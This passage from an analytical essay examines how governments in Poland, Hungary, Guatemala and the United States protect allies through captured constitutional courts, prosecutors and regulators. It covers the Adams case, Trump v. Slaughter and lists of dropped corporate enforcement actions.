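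Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm annulled their election and chose five others, and Duda began swearing in the new judges during the night, just before the Tribunal was due to rule. On 3 December the Tribunal ruled that Civic Platform had lawfully filled three of the seats and that Law and Justice was entitled to fill the other two. Law and Justice ignored the ruling and kept all five seats. Its three judges whose seats had already been lawfully filled became known as the "doubles".

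For the next year, Law and Justice passed laws to reshape the system, the Tribunal struck them down, and the government refused to publish the rulings, according to European Pravda's *How political infighting paralysed Poland's constitutional court* (2026). The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not let the doubles hear cases. His term ended in December 2016, and Duda replaced him with Julia Przyłębska, who was widely seen as loyal to the party. She let the doubles hear cases.

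If Law and Justice had held a supermajority, as Hungary's ruling party did, it could have amended the constitution to create new seats or end the old judges' terms. Joński adds that lacking one also made the Tribunal more valuable to the party. A party that can't change the constitution's text can still change what it means if it controls the judges who interpret it. In October 2020 the Tribunal ruled that abortion on the ground of a severe foetal defect was unconstitutional, which ended most legal abortions in Poland without a vote in the Sejm.

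One of the doubles, the constitutional scholar Lech Morawski, defended the party's approach as a "republican" reading of the constitution that gave more weight to patriotism, the Church and a strong state. Judges may reasonably disagree about that reading, but it doesn't explain why the government could ignore a ruling on who the judges were.

### The fight over Poland's ordinary judges

In 2017 the party turned to the rest of the judiciary. That July, after large protests, Duda vetoed two of its three bills but signed the third, which gave the justice minister six months to replace the presidents of ordinary courts. The minister replaced roughly 150 presidents and their deputies. In December Duda signed revised versions of the bills he had vetoed.

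One of these laws changed the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. The constitution reserves 15 of the council's 25 seats for judges but doesn't say who elects them, and other judges had always done so. The new law had the Sejm elect them instead and cut short the four-year terms of the sitting members. The party used a gap in the constitution to change who elects the judges, but removing the sitting members early was much harder to defend.

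The other law cut the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which affected 27 of the 72. Judges could ask Poland's president for permission to stay, and he could refuse without giving a reason. Małgorzata Gersdorf, the court's president, kept coming to work because the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until 2020. In October 2018 the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law while it considered the case. Poland obeyed, and the judges returned within weeks. In its final judgment, in June 2019, the European court ruled that the retirement law had violated EU law. Hungary's judges had won a similar case only after others had taken their posts, but in Poland the interim order came before the government had finished replacing the judges.

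The same Polish law created a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court, staffed by nominees of the new council. The chamber could lift judges' immunity and suspend them. In 2017 Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge, ordered prosecutors to reopen a dropped investigation into whether the ruling party had held a parliamentary vote unlawfully. He let journalists hear him explain the decision, and prosecutors accused him of revealing details of the investigation. Because of that accusation, the chamber suspended him and cut his pay in 2020, and he could not return to work for two years.

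The European Court of Justice ruled against the chamber in July 2021. When Poland kept it going, the court fined the country €1 million a day, and the government replaced the chamber with a new one in 2022. In May 2021, the Strasbourg court had held in *Xero Flor v. Poland* that a panel of the Constitutional Tribunal that included a double was not a lawful court. The Polish government responded by having the captured Tribunal declare parts of the European treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. By February 2023 the Strasbourg court had 323 cases pending about the independence of Polish judges, according to Scheppele, and Poland announced that it would not obey that court's interim orders on the subject.

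Many ordinary Polish judges nevertheless remained independent. Poland had about 10,000 judges, and most held permanent posts under a constitution that Law and Justice could not amend. The government had to bring disciplinary proceedings against each judge it wanted to remove, whereas in Venezuela a commission could dismiss provisional judges without a hearing. The largest Polish judges' association, Iustitia, publicly defended colleagues under investigation. Judges also sent questions about their own independence to the European Court of Justice, whose rulings gave them legal grounds to resist even when the government ignored the court. By the time the party lost power in 2023, the new council had nominated only a minority of the judges.

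### What the governments could and could not get

Venezuela's supreme court gave the country's rulers almost everything they wanted. It left an elected parliament powerless and later approved an election result without published evidence. It also controlled the careers of lower-court judges, most of whom lacked tenure, so a government ally on trial would have had good reason to expect help.

Orbán got a constitutional court that seldom blocked anything important to him, and people friendly to him led many ordinary courts. His control over individual judges was weaker. The National Judicial Council, a body elected by judges, openly fought Handó over appointments. In 2019 the government also shelved a plan for separate administrative courts, which would have heard disputes with the state and been under the justice minister's influence.

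Law and Justice got the rulings it wanted on abortion and against the European treaties, but other Polish judges did not accept the Tribunal's authority. In November 2022 the Supreme Administrative Court described it as "infected with lawlessness". The Tribunal could not try anyone, so a party ally charged with fraud might well have come before a judge who was independent of the party. The justice minister had much more control over whether prosecutors charged the ally, because he had also been Poland's chief prosecutor since 2016.

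## Prosecution services that spare the government's allies

The Polish judges who had to retire early had good reason to fight back. But when a prosecutor drops a case against a friend of the government, the person most directly affected benefits, so he won't appeal, and there is no judgment for a higher court to overturn.

A ruler who mainly wants to protect his friends may therefore benefit more from a loyal chief prosecutor than from a loyal supreme court. He also needs fewer appointments. Prosecutors usually take orders from superiors, so the chief prosecutor can stop a case anywhere in the country, whereas a court president can't lawfully tell another judge how to rule.

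Selective non-prosecution means declining to charge the ruler's allies for acts that would get other people charged. It is a form of what Corrales calls the non-use of law.

### The duty to charge and how to avoid it

Germany, Italy, Poland and Hungary require prosecutors, with some exceptions, to bring charges when they have enough evidence of a crime. American and English prosecutors have discretion to decline a strong case if it would cost too much or if they think a trial would not serve the public interest.

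The duty to charge is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it begins only once there is enough evidence, and the prosecutor has a large say in how much evidence anyone collects. He can close the investigation early and announce that there was no crime. He can work so slowly that the time limit expires, give a persistent colleague's case to someone else, or charge a minor offence and leave out the serious one. A prosecutor with discretion over whether to charge can do all of this too, but he may not need to, because he can say that his office has other priorities.

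### Hungary under Péter Polt

Hungary's prosecution service is formally independent of the government. Parliament elects the chief prosecutor for nine years by a two-thirds vote, which ought to produce a candidate acceptable to more than one party. But in 2010 Fidesz had enough votes on its own, and it elected Péter Polt, a former Fidesz parliamentary candidate who had already held the post from 2000 to 2006.

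The rules then made Polt very hard to replace. Since 2021 parliament has needed a two-thirds vote to remove a chief prosecutor, and one whose term has expired stays on until parliament elects a successor, according to a joint submission to the European Commission by Amnesty International Hungary (2026) and seven other Hungarian groups. So slightly more than a third of the members could keep him in office indefinitely. In 2025 he resigned early and became president of the Constitutional Court. Fidesz elected his chief of cabinet to succeed him for a new nine-year term, less than a year before it lost an election.

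The best-known case from Polt's time concerns Elios, a company that modernized street lamps in Hungarian towns between 2011 and 2015, partly with EU money. István Tiborcz, who married Orbán's daughter in 2013, sat on its board until 2014 and sold his stake in 2015, according to Euronews' *Hungarian police find no crime in projects disputed by EU anti-fraud office* (2018). After an opposition party complained, the police investigated and closed the case in 2016 without finding a crime, according to the civil liberties network Liberties.

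OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, can investigate and make recommendations but can't charge anyone. In January 2018 it sent Hungary the results of a two-year inquiry into 35 Elios contracts. According to Index's *Elios investigation closed* (2018), OLAF had found evidence of fraud and organized crime in 17 of them and recommended withdrawing €43.7 million of EU support. County prosecutors ordered a new investigation, but the police closed that one too in November 2018, again saying there had been no crime, as Federalna's *Mađarska ponovo otvara istragu o projektima kompanije povezane s Orbánovim zetom* (2026) reports.

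OLAF and the police drew different conclusions from some of the same evidence. The investigative site Direkt36 had published a secret recording from 2012 showing that Elios was involved in preparing a project in the town of Szekszárd nearly two years before it won the tender. OLAF accepted that the mayor and an Elios manager had discussed the project months before the government published the tender. The police examined the recording and decided it was not evidence of anything illegal.

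Átlátszó's *Running in the family* (2019) argues that the investigators overlooked key evidence and that the prosecutors supervising them shared the blame. The government also decided not to send the Elios invoices to Brussels. Hungarian taxpayers paid them instead, and OLAF lost its right to investigate, according to Átlátszó.

On 3 December 2026, after the change of government, the chief prosecutor's office ordered the investigation to resume because the case had not been sufficiently investigated (Reuters, *Hungarian prosecutors reopen EU funds case linked to Orban’s son-in-law*, 2026). No court has yet tested the evidence, and Tiborcz's office says it trusts that the inquiry will settle all the facts (Gazda, *Tiborcz-reakció az Elios-nyomozás újraindítására*, 2026).

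### What Hungary's figures conceal

Polt's defenders could cite figures from the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026). Hungarian prosecutors bring charges after 60 per cent of OLAF's recommendations, against an EU average of 37 per cent, and they reported a 43 per cent rise in corruption indictments.

But a prosecution service could spare every friend of the prime minister and still have a high rate. If OLAF sent it 100 recommendations and three concerned those friends, dropping all three would lower the rate by at most three percentage points. Petty cases also inflate the corruption figures. Amnesty International Hungary points out that a doctor who accepts small payments from dozens of patients can count as hundreds of crimes. The prosecution service keeps no separate figures on high-level corruption because it says the term has no clear definition.

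The service did charge some prominent people. In 2022 it indicted Pál Völner, a former deputy justice minister, for allegedly taking bribes to rig the appointment of bailiffs. György Simonka, a former governing-party member of parliament, is on trial for alleged budget fraud. But by July 2026 neither case had reached a first-instance decision on the merits. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) describes the overall result as "de facto impunity".

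The prosecutors could also move quickly. In early 2025 they twice questioned Ferenc Biró, the head of Hungary's anti-corruption authority, as a suspect, partly because he had allegedly used public money to lease a car for his wife. He denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors indicted him in June 2026, after Orbán had left office, so the accusations may have had some substance. By January 2026, the authorities had not questioned the central bank's former governor in a much larger case, about money missing from foundations the bank had funded.

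### Poland: a politician in charge of every case

Poland separated the offices of justice minister and chief prosecutor in 2010. The Law and Justice party merged them again in March 2016, and Zbigniew Ziobro held both until 2023. The new law let him give any prosecutor written orders about an individual case, including which investigative steps to take. He could also overrule a subordinate's decision, take over the case, or give journalists information from an ongoing investigation. Another clause exempted prosecutors from discipline for acts done solely in the public interest, which gave some protection to those who obeyed.

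A reasonable argument for the merger is that voters hold the government responsible for crime, so perhaps a minister should direct the people who fight it. The US attorney general also sits in the cabinet. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected in 2017 that Ziobro had too much power over individual cases and that there were too few safeguards against misusing it.

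In April 2020 a Warsaw prosecutor, Ewa Wrzosek, opened an investigation into whether holding a presidential election during the pandemic would endanger lives. Her superiors took the case from her and closed it the same day. In January 2021 they sent her to work in a town about 300 kilometres away, at two days' notice. Judges could do little about such decisions. When Judge Tuleya ordered prosecutors to reopen their investigation of the disputed parliamentary vote, they did so and then closed it again.

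### Guatemala: protecting some and pursuing others

Consuelo Porras became Guatemala's attorney general in 2018. In July 2021 she fired Juan Francisco Sandoval, who led the country's special anti-corruption unit, and he fled abroad within hours. Sandoval said she had obstructed investigations involving President Alejandro Giammattei. Giammattei denied wrongdoing, and Porras's office accused Sandoval of misconduct. Giammattei appointed Porras to a second term in May 2022. The US State Department sanctioned her that month, accusing her of ordering prosecutors to ignore cases for political reasons and of firing those who investigated corruption.

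Under Porras, prosecutors also went after former colleagues. Virginia Laparra, who had led the anti-corruption unit's office in Guatemala's second city, had reported a judge she suspected of leaking confidential information. Prosecutors charged her over how she made the report, and in December 2022 a court sentenced her to four years in prison. An honest prosecutor who saw that happen would have had good reason to leave the government's friends alone, even without orders.

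Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, won the presidency in 2023, but by law he could not dismiss Porras unless a court first convicted her of a crime committed in office. Her term ran until May 2026, so for more than two years of his presidency, the old government's allies still had a chief prosecutor he had not chosen.

### The Adams case

In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged the city's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery, fraud and soliciting illegal foreign donations. He pleaded not guilty. Adams was a Democrat, but he courted Trump after the 2024 election. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, then the acting second-in-command at the Justice Department, ordered the prosecutors to drop the case without prejudice, which meant the department could bring it again.

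Bove wrote that he had reached this decision "without assessing the strength of the evidence". He said the charges had come too close to the 2025 mayoral election and looked political, since Adams had criticized President Joe Biden's immigration policy. He also said they were distracting Adams from helping Trump enforce immigration law.

Danielle Sassoon, a conservative whom Trump's administration had made acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, refused to carry out the order. She wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had offered what amounted to his help on immigration in exchange for a dismissal. Adams's lawyer denied this. Sassoon resigned, and Bove moved the case to the Public Integrity Section, a Washington unit that the department had created after Watergate to prosecute corrupt officials. Its leaders resigned too. At least seven prosecutors had left by the time Bove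 found a lawyer in the section who would sign the request to dismiss the case.

An American court has to approve the dismissal of an indictment, so Judge Dale Ho could examine Bove's reasons. He found no evidence that the original prosecutors had acted improperly, and he wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain". But he could not make the department prosecute. If he dismissed the case without prejudice, the department could revive the charges, and Adams would appear to depend on the administration's goodwill for his freedom. Ho therefore dismissed it with prejudice on 2 April 2025, which permanently barred those charges.

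The ruling took away the administration's leverage over Adams, but it also gave him better protection than Bove had offered. Ho could rule on the dismissal only because a grand jury had already indicted Adams. No judge would have reviewed a decision to drop the investigation before the indictment.

The Public Integrity Section shrank from about three dozen lawyers at the start of 2025 to a handful by the end of the year. A unit that small can't bring many cases, even if nobody orders it to spare particular politicians.

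### Weak evidence, new priorities or favouritism?

Prosecutors across the EU bring charges after little more than a third of OLAF's recommendations, so the closing of the Elios case was not unusual in itself. It looks suspicious because the police found no crime where OLAF had found evidence of fraud in 17 contracts, and because the prime minister's son-in-law had been a part-owner of the company. But the police may have applied a stricter standard of proof than OLAF did.

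The Adams case is much clearer. Bove's own memo rules out weak evidence as the reason for dropping the charges, and the prosecutors who knew the case best resigned rather than drop them.

A new government may also reasonably care more about drug gangs than about campaign donations, but a real change of priorities should help its opponents as much as its friends. In autumn 2025 the Justice Department charged two of Trump's adversaries, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, after Trump had publicly called for their prosecution. Both denied the charges, and a judge dismissed the two cases that November because the prosecutor who brought them had been unlawfully appointed. A general loss of interest in officials' misconduct does not easily explain both these cases and the Adams dismissal.

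A government that replaces a captured prosecutor can face the same suspicion. The Center for American Progress's *Hungary After Orbán* (2026) describes a raid on a Fidesz data centre and the detention of a conservative influencer on a terrorism charge that did not stand up. It accepts that investigators may have had legitimate grounds, but warns that poorly explained actions can look like retaliation.

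All these examples come from cases that somebody opened. If an engineer never reports her employer, a government ally, because she expects the prosecutor to ignore her, the employer is just as protected, but there is no case file to examine. The known cases therefore probably understate how much protection allies receive.

### Ways round a captured prosecutor

Some countries let private people prosecute. In Spain a group called Manos Limpias used this right to put the king's sister, Cristina de Borbón, on trial for tax fraud in 2016, although the public prosecutor opposed charging her. The court acquitted her the next year, so the prosecutor may have been right, but the case shows that a private accuser can force a trial.

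Hungary created a weaker version in 2022, under pressure from the EU. Outsiders can ask a court to review a decision to drop a corruption case, and may eventually be able to prosecute it themselves. In 2025 they filed 85 motions, of which the court granted seven and rejected or ended 71. The anti-corruption group K-Monitor won a new investigation into one of Tiborcz's business interests that year. Polt compared the procedure to a "triggered detonator" that had to be stopped at the very beginning to prevent harm. By July 2026 nobody had used it to bring a private prosecution, according to the European Commission. Until parliament extended it in June 2026, the procedure covered only crimes committed since the start of 2023, so it could not have helped with Elios.

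The European Public Prosecutor's Office is a more serious threat to a ruler's friends because, unlike OLAF, it can bring charges, which it does in national courts. It began work in June 2021, and by the end of 2024 it had 2,666 open investigations into suspected crimes against the EU budget. But EU governments can choose not to join. Poland stayed out while Law and Justice governed, and Hungary joined only in July 2026, after Orbán's defeat. The office can now investigate crimes committed in Hungary since June 2021, but not the earlier Elios projects.

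Joining the European office doesn't remove every national obstacle to prosecution. In 2024 Croatia's chief state prosecutor took a case against the health minister away from the European office and gave it to a national unit. In 2025 the European office sent the Greek parliament evidence about two former agriculture ministers. Only parliament can start a prosecution of Greek ministers, and the governing majority chose a general inquiry instead. The European office also couldn't act against the AI executive who secretly gave computing time to a politician's campaign, because the gift would cost the EU budget nothing.

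American state prosecutors have a wider reach, and the president can't dismiss them or pardon people they convict. In January 2021 Trump pardoned his former adviser Steve Bannon, whom federal prosecutors had accused of defrauding donors to a border wall. New York prosecutors charged Bannon over the same scheme, and he pleaded guilty in February 2025 but received no prison time. The New York prosecutors were more successful against Allen Weisselberg, the Trump Organization's finance chief, who went to jail in 2023 for tax fraud. Trump was out of office then, so nobody in the White House was trying to protect Weisselberg.

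A state prosecutor can also charge only state crimes. Federal law overrides state limits on donations to presidential candidates, so the AI executive's gift might not be a state offence if the politician were running for president. The prosecutor would have to charge a different offence, such as making false entries in the company's accounts.

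## Regulators under political control and cases dropped against friendly companies

Prosecutors seldom discover false accounts on their own. They often rely on regulators, who can inspect a company's records before anyone suspects a crime and can fine or sue the company without a prosecutor's help. A ruler who wants to protect a friendly company therefore has good reason to control its regulator too.

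### What makes a regulator independent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, was for decades the standard example of an independent regulator. No more than three of its five commissioners could belong to the same party. They served seven-year terms, longer than a president's, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Some regulators also have their own income so that politicians can't cut off their funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, rather than from Congress.

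A determined government can get around each of these protections. It can remove an official who has a fixed term by abolishing the post. Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, was due to serve until September 2014, but the government replaced his office with a new authority at the end of 2011, and he lost his job. The European Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this was unlawful, a few months before his term would have ended.

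If the law requires a regulator to have members from more than one party, a president can dismiss his opponents and leave their seats empty, which can also stop the regulator from working. The Federal Election Commission, which would handle a complaint about the AI executive's secret gift to a presidential campaign, needs four votes to open an investigation. Trump dismissed one of its Democrats in February 2025, two Republicans resigned, and from May it had only three members. The Justice Department could still prosecute a deliberate violation, but its prosecutors answer to the president.

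A separate income helps a regulator only if its head wants the money. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director under Trump, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

### Hungary: loyalists with long terms

Orbán, by contrast, mostly put loyalists into long fixed terms and made them hard to dismiss. In 2010 parliament filled all five seats on a new Media Council, which awards broadcasting licences, with Fidesz nominees serving nine-year terms. In 2019 the governing parties chose another five members, whose terms were due to run until 2028. The council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, because of minor breaches such as late paperwork, and the station went off the air in February 2021.

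The government could also take a decision away from a regulator. In November 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 newspapers, websites and broadcasters to a single foundation. The competition authority would normally have reviewed a merger of that size, but the government exempted it from review by declaring it of national strategic importance. The government therefore didn't need to dismiss or pressure the authority's officials.

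Protection from dismissal helps loyalists as well as independent members. It preserves independence only if the members were reasonably independent when appointed, so a rule on mixed membership matters as much as a rule on tenure.

### The dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission

When Trump began his second term, the FTC had two Republicans and three Democrats. He chose a new chair on his first day, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, which left two members from each party. In March 2025 he dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. He also dismissed Democratic members of other agencies, including the one that handles workplace discrimination (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over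 agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

Slaughter sued, and she had a strong precedent in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could not dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy. A district court ordered the government to let her return to work, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners for any reason.

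Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasons that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that FTC commissioners use that power when they sue companies on behalf of the United States, under some 80 statutes and for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. If the president can't dismiss them, he argues, voters can't hold anyone responsible for what they do. When one elected person is in charge, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He adds that commissioners who are independent of the president tend to fall under the influence of Congress instead. He also sees no limit to the principle, because if Congress could protect the FTC's members from dismissal, it could presumably do the same for the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

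Guatemala gives this argument some support, since President Arévalo could not dismiss the chief prosecutor he inherited.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agrees that accountability matters but not that it outweighs everything else. Congress may also want officials to apply the law impartially. It gave the FTC long terms, members from both parties and protection from dismissal so that no president could turn the agency against his enemies or use it "to grant favors to allies". She says presidents already had plenty of influence because they chose the chair, helped set the budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties. The FTC's priorities did change from one administration to the next. She adds that Congress gave these agencies so much power because it believed the president would not fully control them. Congress would now probably need enough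 votes to override a veto to take that power back.

Roberts's argument is weakest when the president is doing someone a favour. Voters can punish a president for sparing a friendly company only if they hear about it, and regulators often close investigations without announcing it. A president in his last term also doesn't face another election, although his party does.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worries about the result. Many of these agencies also write binding rules and judge disputes in-house, and as he puts it, "now the house is white". He wants the courts to return those powers to Congress and to independent judges. That would protect companies the president dislikes but do little about the ones he favors, because the president would still decide whether to sue them.

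### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the court ruled five to four for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three liberal justices in holding that Congress may protect Federal Reserve governors from dismissal without cause, and that Trump should have given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. She kept her job while her lawsuit continued, but the court did not decide whether Trump had good enough cause.

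The majority relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816. Those banks were largely free of presidential control, and the majority treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far to the rule that presidents may dismiss senior executive officials at will. Because the Federal Reserve supervises banks, a friendly bank still has one federal regulator that the president doesn't control, but a friendly technology company probably has none.

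### Counting the dropped cases

Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes Trump, keeps the best-known list of federal cases against companies that his second administration inherited and then dropped. It compiles the list from court papers, government announcements, company disclosures and news reports. In early March 2025 the list had 89 companies, a quarter of the companies in the prominent cases it was following, according to Michigan Public (2025). By January 2026, Claypool (2026), in *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, counted 166 companies and 159 enforcement actions, 145 of which had ended while the rest were frozen. By October the list had 205 companies, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*.

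Many of the actions counted were investigations that had not proven an offence and might have ended without charges under any president. The list leaves out cases that never became public, and it groups together very different decisions, from a closed inquiry to a pardon.

The FTC accounted for only 11 of the 159 actions. The Justice Department, the CFPB and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accounted for 128. Trump didn't have to overcome any protection against dismissal to control those three. He could already fire the attorney general and the CFPB's director at will, and the SEC's chair resigned when he took office. Most of the dropped cases therefore had little to do with the court's decision in *Slaughter*, which may matter more for what a president can do in future.

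### Crypto exchanges, lenders and Musk's companies

The SEC sued Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in June 2023 for operating without registering as a securities exchange. In March 2024 a judge let most of the case go ahead. Coinbase later gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and hired Chris LaCivita, a co-manager of his 2024 campaign, as an adviser. The SEC dropped the case in February 2025, saying that it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and that the decision did not reflect any view of the merits.

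A month later, the SEC dropped a similar case against another exchange, Kraken, which had also failed to get it thrown out. Kraken had given $1 million to the inauguration, and its co-founder had given $1 million to support Trump's campaign. In May the SEC dropped a case that had included thirteen charges against Binance, the largest exchange. Trump's family was reportedly discussing buying a stake in Binance's American business, although Binance's founder denied it.

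The SEC's case against Ripple, a company that sells a cryptocurrency called XRP, had got much further through the courts. The agency sued in December 2020, during Trump's first term. In August 2024 a judge ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, far less than the nearly $2 billion the SEC had asked for, and the SEC appealed. Ripple gave $4.9 million to the inauguration, and in 2025 the SEC dropped its appeal. Both sides also asked the judge to cut the penalty to $50 million, but she refused, so Ripple still owed the full $125 million.

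Claypool estimates that companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. About $1.8 billion of that, or 58 per cent, is the difference between what the SEC wanted from Ripple and what the judge ordered. But the judge had rejected the larger sum while Joe Biden was president, so Trump's SEC gave up only a chance of winning more on appeal, which is worth much less than $1.8 billion.

In December 2024 the CFPB sued Bank of America, two other large banks and the operator of the payment network Zelle for failing to protect customers from fraud. It dropped the case the following March, before any court had ruled on it. Bank of America had given $500,000 to Trump's inauguration. Toyota, which gave $1 million, also benefited from a CFPB decision. Its lending arm had settled with the bureau in 2023 over several complaints, including that it sent customers trying to cancel a product to a dead-end hotline.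 In 2025 the bureau ended the settlement early, which according to Claypool let Toyota leave $40 million unpaid. The Consumer Federation of America's *Trump's CFPB Has Let More Than 40 Lawbreakers Off the Hook* (2025) reports that the bureau had dismissed or weakened 42 public actions by October 2025, typically without explanation.

Elon Musk gave far more than any of these companies, spending over $290 million to help elect Trump, and then led the administration's effort to shrink the government. In 2023 the Justice Department had accused his rocket company, SpaceX, of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX argued that the department's in-house judges were unconstitutional, and a federal court in Texas paused the case. The department dropped the case in February 2025 without giving a public reason. The Labor Department also told Musk's car company, Tesla, that it had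 stopped an investigation into possible discrimination because Trump had signed an order ending that kind of investigation for all federal contractors.

A third decision affected Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. The Agriculture Department's inspector general, Phyllis Fong, had been investigating how the company treated test monkeys. Trump dismissed her and 16 other inspectors general in his first week.

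### Favours or a change of policy?

A donation followed by a dropped case doesn't prove that the company bought a favour. Trump had promised to regulate business less, and a company that is already in trouble has more reason than others to donate.

The best test of whether officials were following a general policy is to compare companies that faced similar cases. If they were, officials should have spared companies without ties to Trump about as often as those with ties. Donors should still have faced action in areas where the policy had not changed. Officials should also have been able to justify each decision by a rule they applied to everyone.

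Claypool found that 55 of the 166 companies had ties to the administration. That is little evidence of favouritism without the number of companies with ties whose cases went ahead. Suppose there were 480 companies on the original list. If 160 of them had ties, the administration spared 34 per cent of those with ties and 35 per cent of those without, which suggests no favouritism. If only 80 had ties, the figures would be 69 per cent and 28 per cent, which would be hard to explain by policy alone. Claypool doesn't report how many companies on the original list had ties, so we can't tell which of these invented examples is closer to the truth.

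His definition of a tie is also broad. He counts DuPont because a nominee to a post at the Environmental Protection Agency had reportedly worked for the company for over 30 years, and the betting company Polymarket because its chief executive was invited to a White House event.

General policy explains a large share of the dropped cases. By March 2025 the CFPB had stopped nearly every publicly known case, according to Public Citizen's *Enforcement Actions Against Over 100 Corporations Stopped by Trump*, so it wasn't singling out friendly companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Enforcement of Polluters Has Dropped Under Trump* (2026) reports that federal action against polluters also fell below its level in the first year of previous administrations, including Trump's first.

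In May 2025 the Labor Department closed investigations into whether Scale AI, Upwork and HireArt had complied with wage law. Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, had given $125,000 to the inauguration, and one of its former executives had a senior job in the White House, but Claypool lists no ties for Upwork or HireArt. Eight days earlier, the department had announced that it would stop enforcing a Biden-era rule on which workers count as contractors.

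The FTC's decision to drop a price-discrimination suit against PepsiCo, which had given $500,000, also has an innocent explanation. The agency's Republicans had voted against bringing the suit in January 2025, when they were still in the minority.

Some large donors still faced enforcement, including Amazon, Meta and Google, which had each given $1 million. In September 2025 the FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon for misleading customers about subscriptions. It also took Meta to trial in 2025 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and appealed when Meta won. The Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its web browser. Truthout's *Trump Has Shielded 165 Companies From Federal Enforcement Actions Since January* reports that the administration withdrew or halted nearly 50 of more than 140 federal actions against technology companies in its first six months, so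 about two thirds were continuing. Even Musk still faced a case at the end of the year, which the SEC had brought in January 2025 because he disclosed his purchase of Twitter shares too late, though by then he and Trump had publicly quarrelled.

A few cases are much harder to explain by policy:

- The SEC had accused the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun of fraud, including sham trades to make a token look popular. In 2025 it joined him in asking a court to pause the case. Doubts about whether crypto companies must register don't explain leniency towards alleged fraud. Sun, who disputes the charges, had spent $193.6 million on Trump's crypto ventures, by Claypool's count.
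- A federal prosecutor in Los Angeles was pursuing Fat Brands, a restaurant company, and its former chief executive over $47 million in allegedly disguised payments. According to news reports that Claypool cites, Trump himself dismissed the prosecutor, and the Justice Department later moved to drop the charges. The company had given $100,000 to the inauguration.
- In January 2025, ten days after Trump took office, the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying a rival, Juniper Networks. The company hired two of Trump's allies to argue for the deal, and the department settled just before the trial. It said the settlement protected competition. It then dismissed two senior antitrust officials, one of whom, Roger Alford, said that well-connected lobbyists had got their way over the antitrust lawyers. The department denied this.

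In each of these, officials made a special decision about one company. Alford's protest also resembles the resignations over the Adams prosecution.

It is hard to tell whether the crypto exchanges' cases were dropped as favors. Claypool's table of companies with ties includes at least 14 crypto companies, and he counts only 22 dropped crypto actions. Because almost the whole industry has given money to the president or done business with him, there are few crypto companies without ties to use for comparison. The policy may have been sincere, since Trump campaigned on it, or the industry may have paid for it. Public Citizen's *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* reports that companies that benefited from dropped cases later gave $210.5 million to a political fund that supports Trump. They may have given out of gratitude or to keep a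 friendly government in power.

In a 2014 study of SEC enforcement under earlier presidents, the accounting scholar Maria Correia found that companies with long-standing political connections, through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC action and paid lower penalties when they did. This doesn't prove favouritism, because connected companies may simply break fewer rules. But it does suggest that independent regulators were never completely immune to influence, and that Trump's critics should not compare his record with a perfect one.

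General policy probably accounts for most of the dropped cases, and personal favours for a smaller number. An ally who is deciding whether to break the law can rely on general policy only if the government has stopped pursuing his kind of offence. A favour could cover any offence, but he has to trust the president to grant it. Most of these cases were also civil ones in which a company risked money, so they are weaker evidence about whether an executive can expect to avoid prison.

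### What other enforcers could still do

Several state attorneys general took over where federal regulators had stopped. Oregon sued Coinbase in April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its own case. New York sued Zelle's operator that August. A group of states also persuaded the judge reviewing the Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement to let them argue against it. But states can't replace every federal case, because they have no general power to enforce federal securities law and few have the staff to take on several large companies at once.

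Private plaintiffs can recover large sums when many people have suffered the same loss. In February 2025 the CFPB dropped a case accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of interest, but the bank agreed the same year to pay $425 million to settle a lawsuit by the savers themselves. A secret gift to a politician has no such obvious victims, so private lawsuits would be less useful against the AI executive.

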